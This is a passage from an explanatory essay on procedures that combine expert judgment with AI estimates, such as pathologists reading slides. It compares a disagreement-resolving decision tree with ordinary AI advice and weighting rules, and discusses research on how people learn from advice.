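The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.8, the total is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%, which is higher than the accuracy of either a person or the AI alone. The first person and the AI disagree in 38% of cases, so the tree needs an average of 1.38 human judgments per case. With the same pathologists, the tree is less accurate than the AI alone once the AI is right more than about 84% of the time, because the less accurate second pathologist then overturns too many of the AI's correct answers.

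Real errors aren't independent, which lowers that limit. In six datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and geopolitical forecasting, Berger and colleagues found that the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets.

*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with ordinary AI advice, using over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets, four of them medical. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points in the pooled data. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

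The gain came from how the two procedures settle disagreements between people and the AI. When the AI disagreed and was right, people with ordinary advice adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second person in the tree reached the right answer 71% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people with ordinary advice kept their right answer 80% of the time, while the second person was right only 47% of the time. At these rates, ten slides like those in the table would yield an average of 7.9 right decisions with the tree and 7.5 with ordinary advice.

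The tree is therefore worse at catching the AI's errors. It was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those gaps stayed the same, the tree would be more accurate overall as long as the AI was right in more than about 53% of cases. An employer worried mainly about the AI's rare mistakes might still prefer ordinary advice.

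The tree's benefit also depends on how accurate the second person is. For the least accurate third of participants, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points when the second person came from the most accurate third, but was about a point worse when the second person was no more accurate than they were. A hospital could have its senior specialists act as the second person, since they would see only the disputed cases.

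These results come from recombining decisions that people had already made alone, so nobody in the data was working in a tree. A first reader who knows the AI provides a check might take less care. A second reader who receives only disputed cases knows that each one is difficult, which could make them more careful or more inclined to guess what the AI said. The tree also takes more human work than ordinary advice, and Berger and colleagues did not test whether a second person would have helped as much if both had seen the AI's answer.

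### What fixed procedures give up

A fixed weighting rule ignores what an expert knows about an unusual case. If the software analyses the wrong part of a slide and reports 90%, while the pathologist correctly estimates 40%, a rule that gives the AI a weight of 0.8 produces 80%. The employer could let experts flag unusual cases, such as a badly stained slide, before they see the AI's estimate, so that they can't make an exception merely because they dislike its number. But they would then miss cases where the software had analysed the wrong area, because they could discover that only by looking at its work.

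The tree does better here, because a disagreement sends the case to a second pathologist. But if the first pathologist disagreed because of something the patient said, the second would need to hear about it, and would then no longer be judging independently.

Keeping the AI's estimates from experts also prevents them from learning from those estimates. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) reports that advice improved people's first estimates on later questions. In one experiment, 189 students estimated airline distances. Once some of them began receiving other people's estimates as advice, their first estimates were off by an average of 47%, compared with 70% for students who received none. Advice reduced the error of final estimates by 28 percentage points in total, and only 5 of those came from moving toward the advice on the question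 at hand. The students had apparently learned from earlier advice whether they tended to guess too high or too low.

Across three experiments, this learning accounted for at least three quarters of the benefit of good advice. Poor advice did no significant harm. In the third experiment, advice from the best of 76 earlier participants reduced the average error of first estimates from about 62% to 34%, while advice from the worst left it roughly unchanged. This was true even when students weren't told how good their advisor was.

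Experts would probably learn less than the students did. The students started with very large errors, so they had a lot to gain from learning the rough size of the right answer, which a specialist already knows. The advisors were also people rather than AIs, though the business students who rated companies with an AI's help seem to have learned from it in a similar way.

Experts could see the AI's estimate after the decision on a case is final, which would let them learn from it without affecting that decision, but it would affect later ones. Schultze and colleagues think that people partly adopt their advisor's tendency to estimate high or low. A pathologist who learns from an AI that reads 10 points too high may start to read too high as well. The rule would then average two estimates with the same error, and the tree would accept more wrong answers because the pathologist and the AI agreed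 on them. If the true answer becomes known, experts could see it instead of the AI's estimate and learn without picking up the AI's mistakes.
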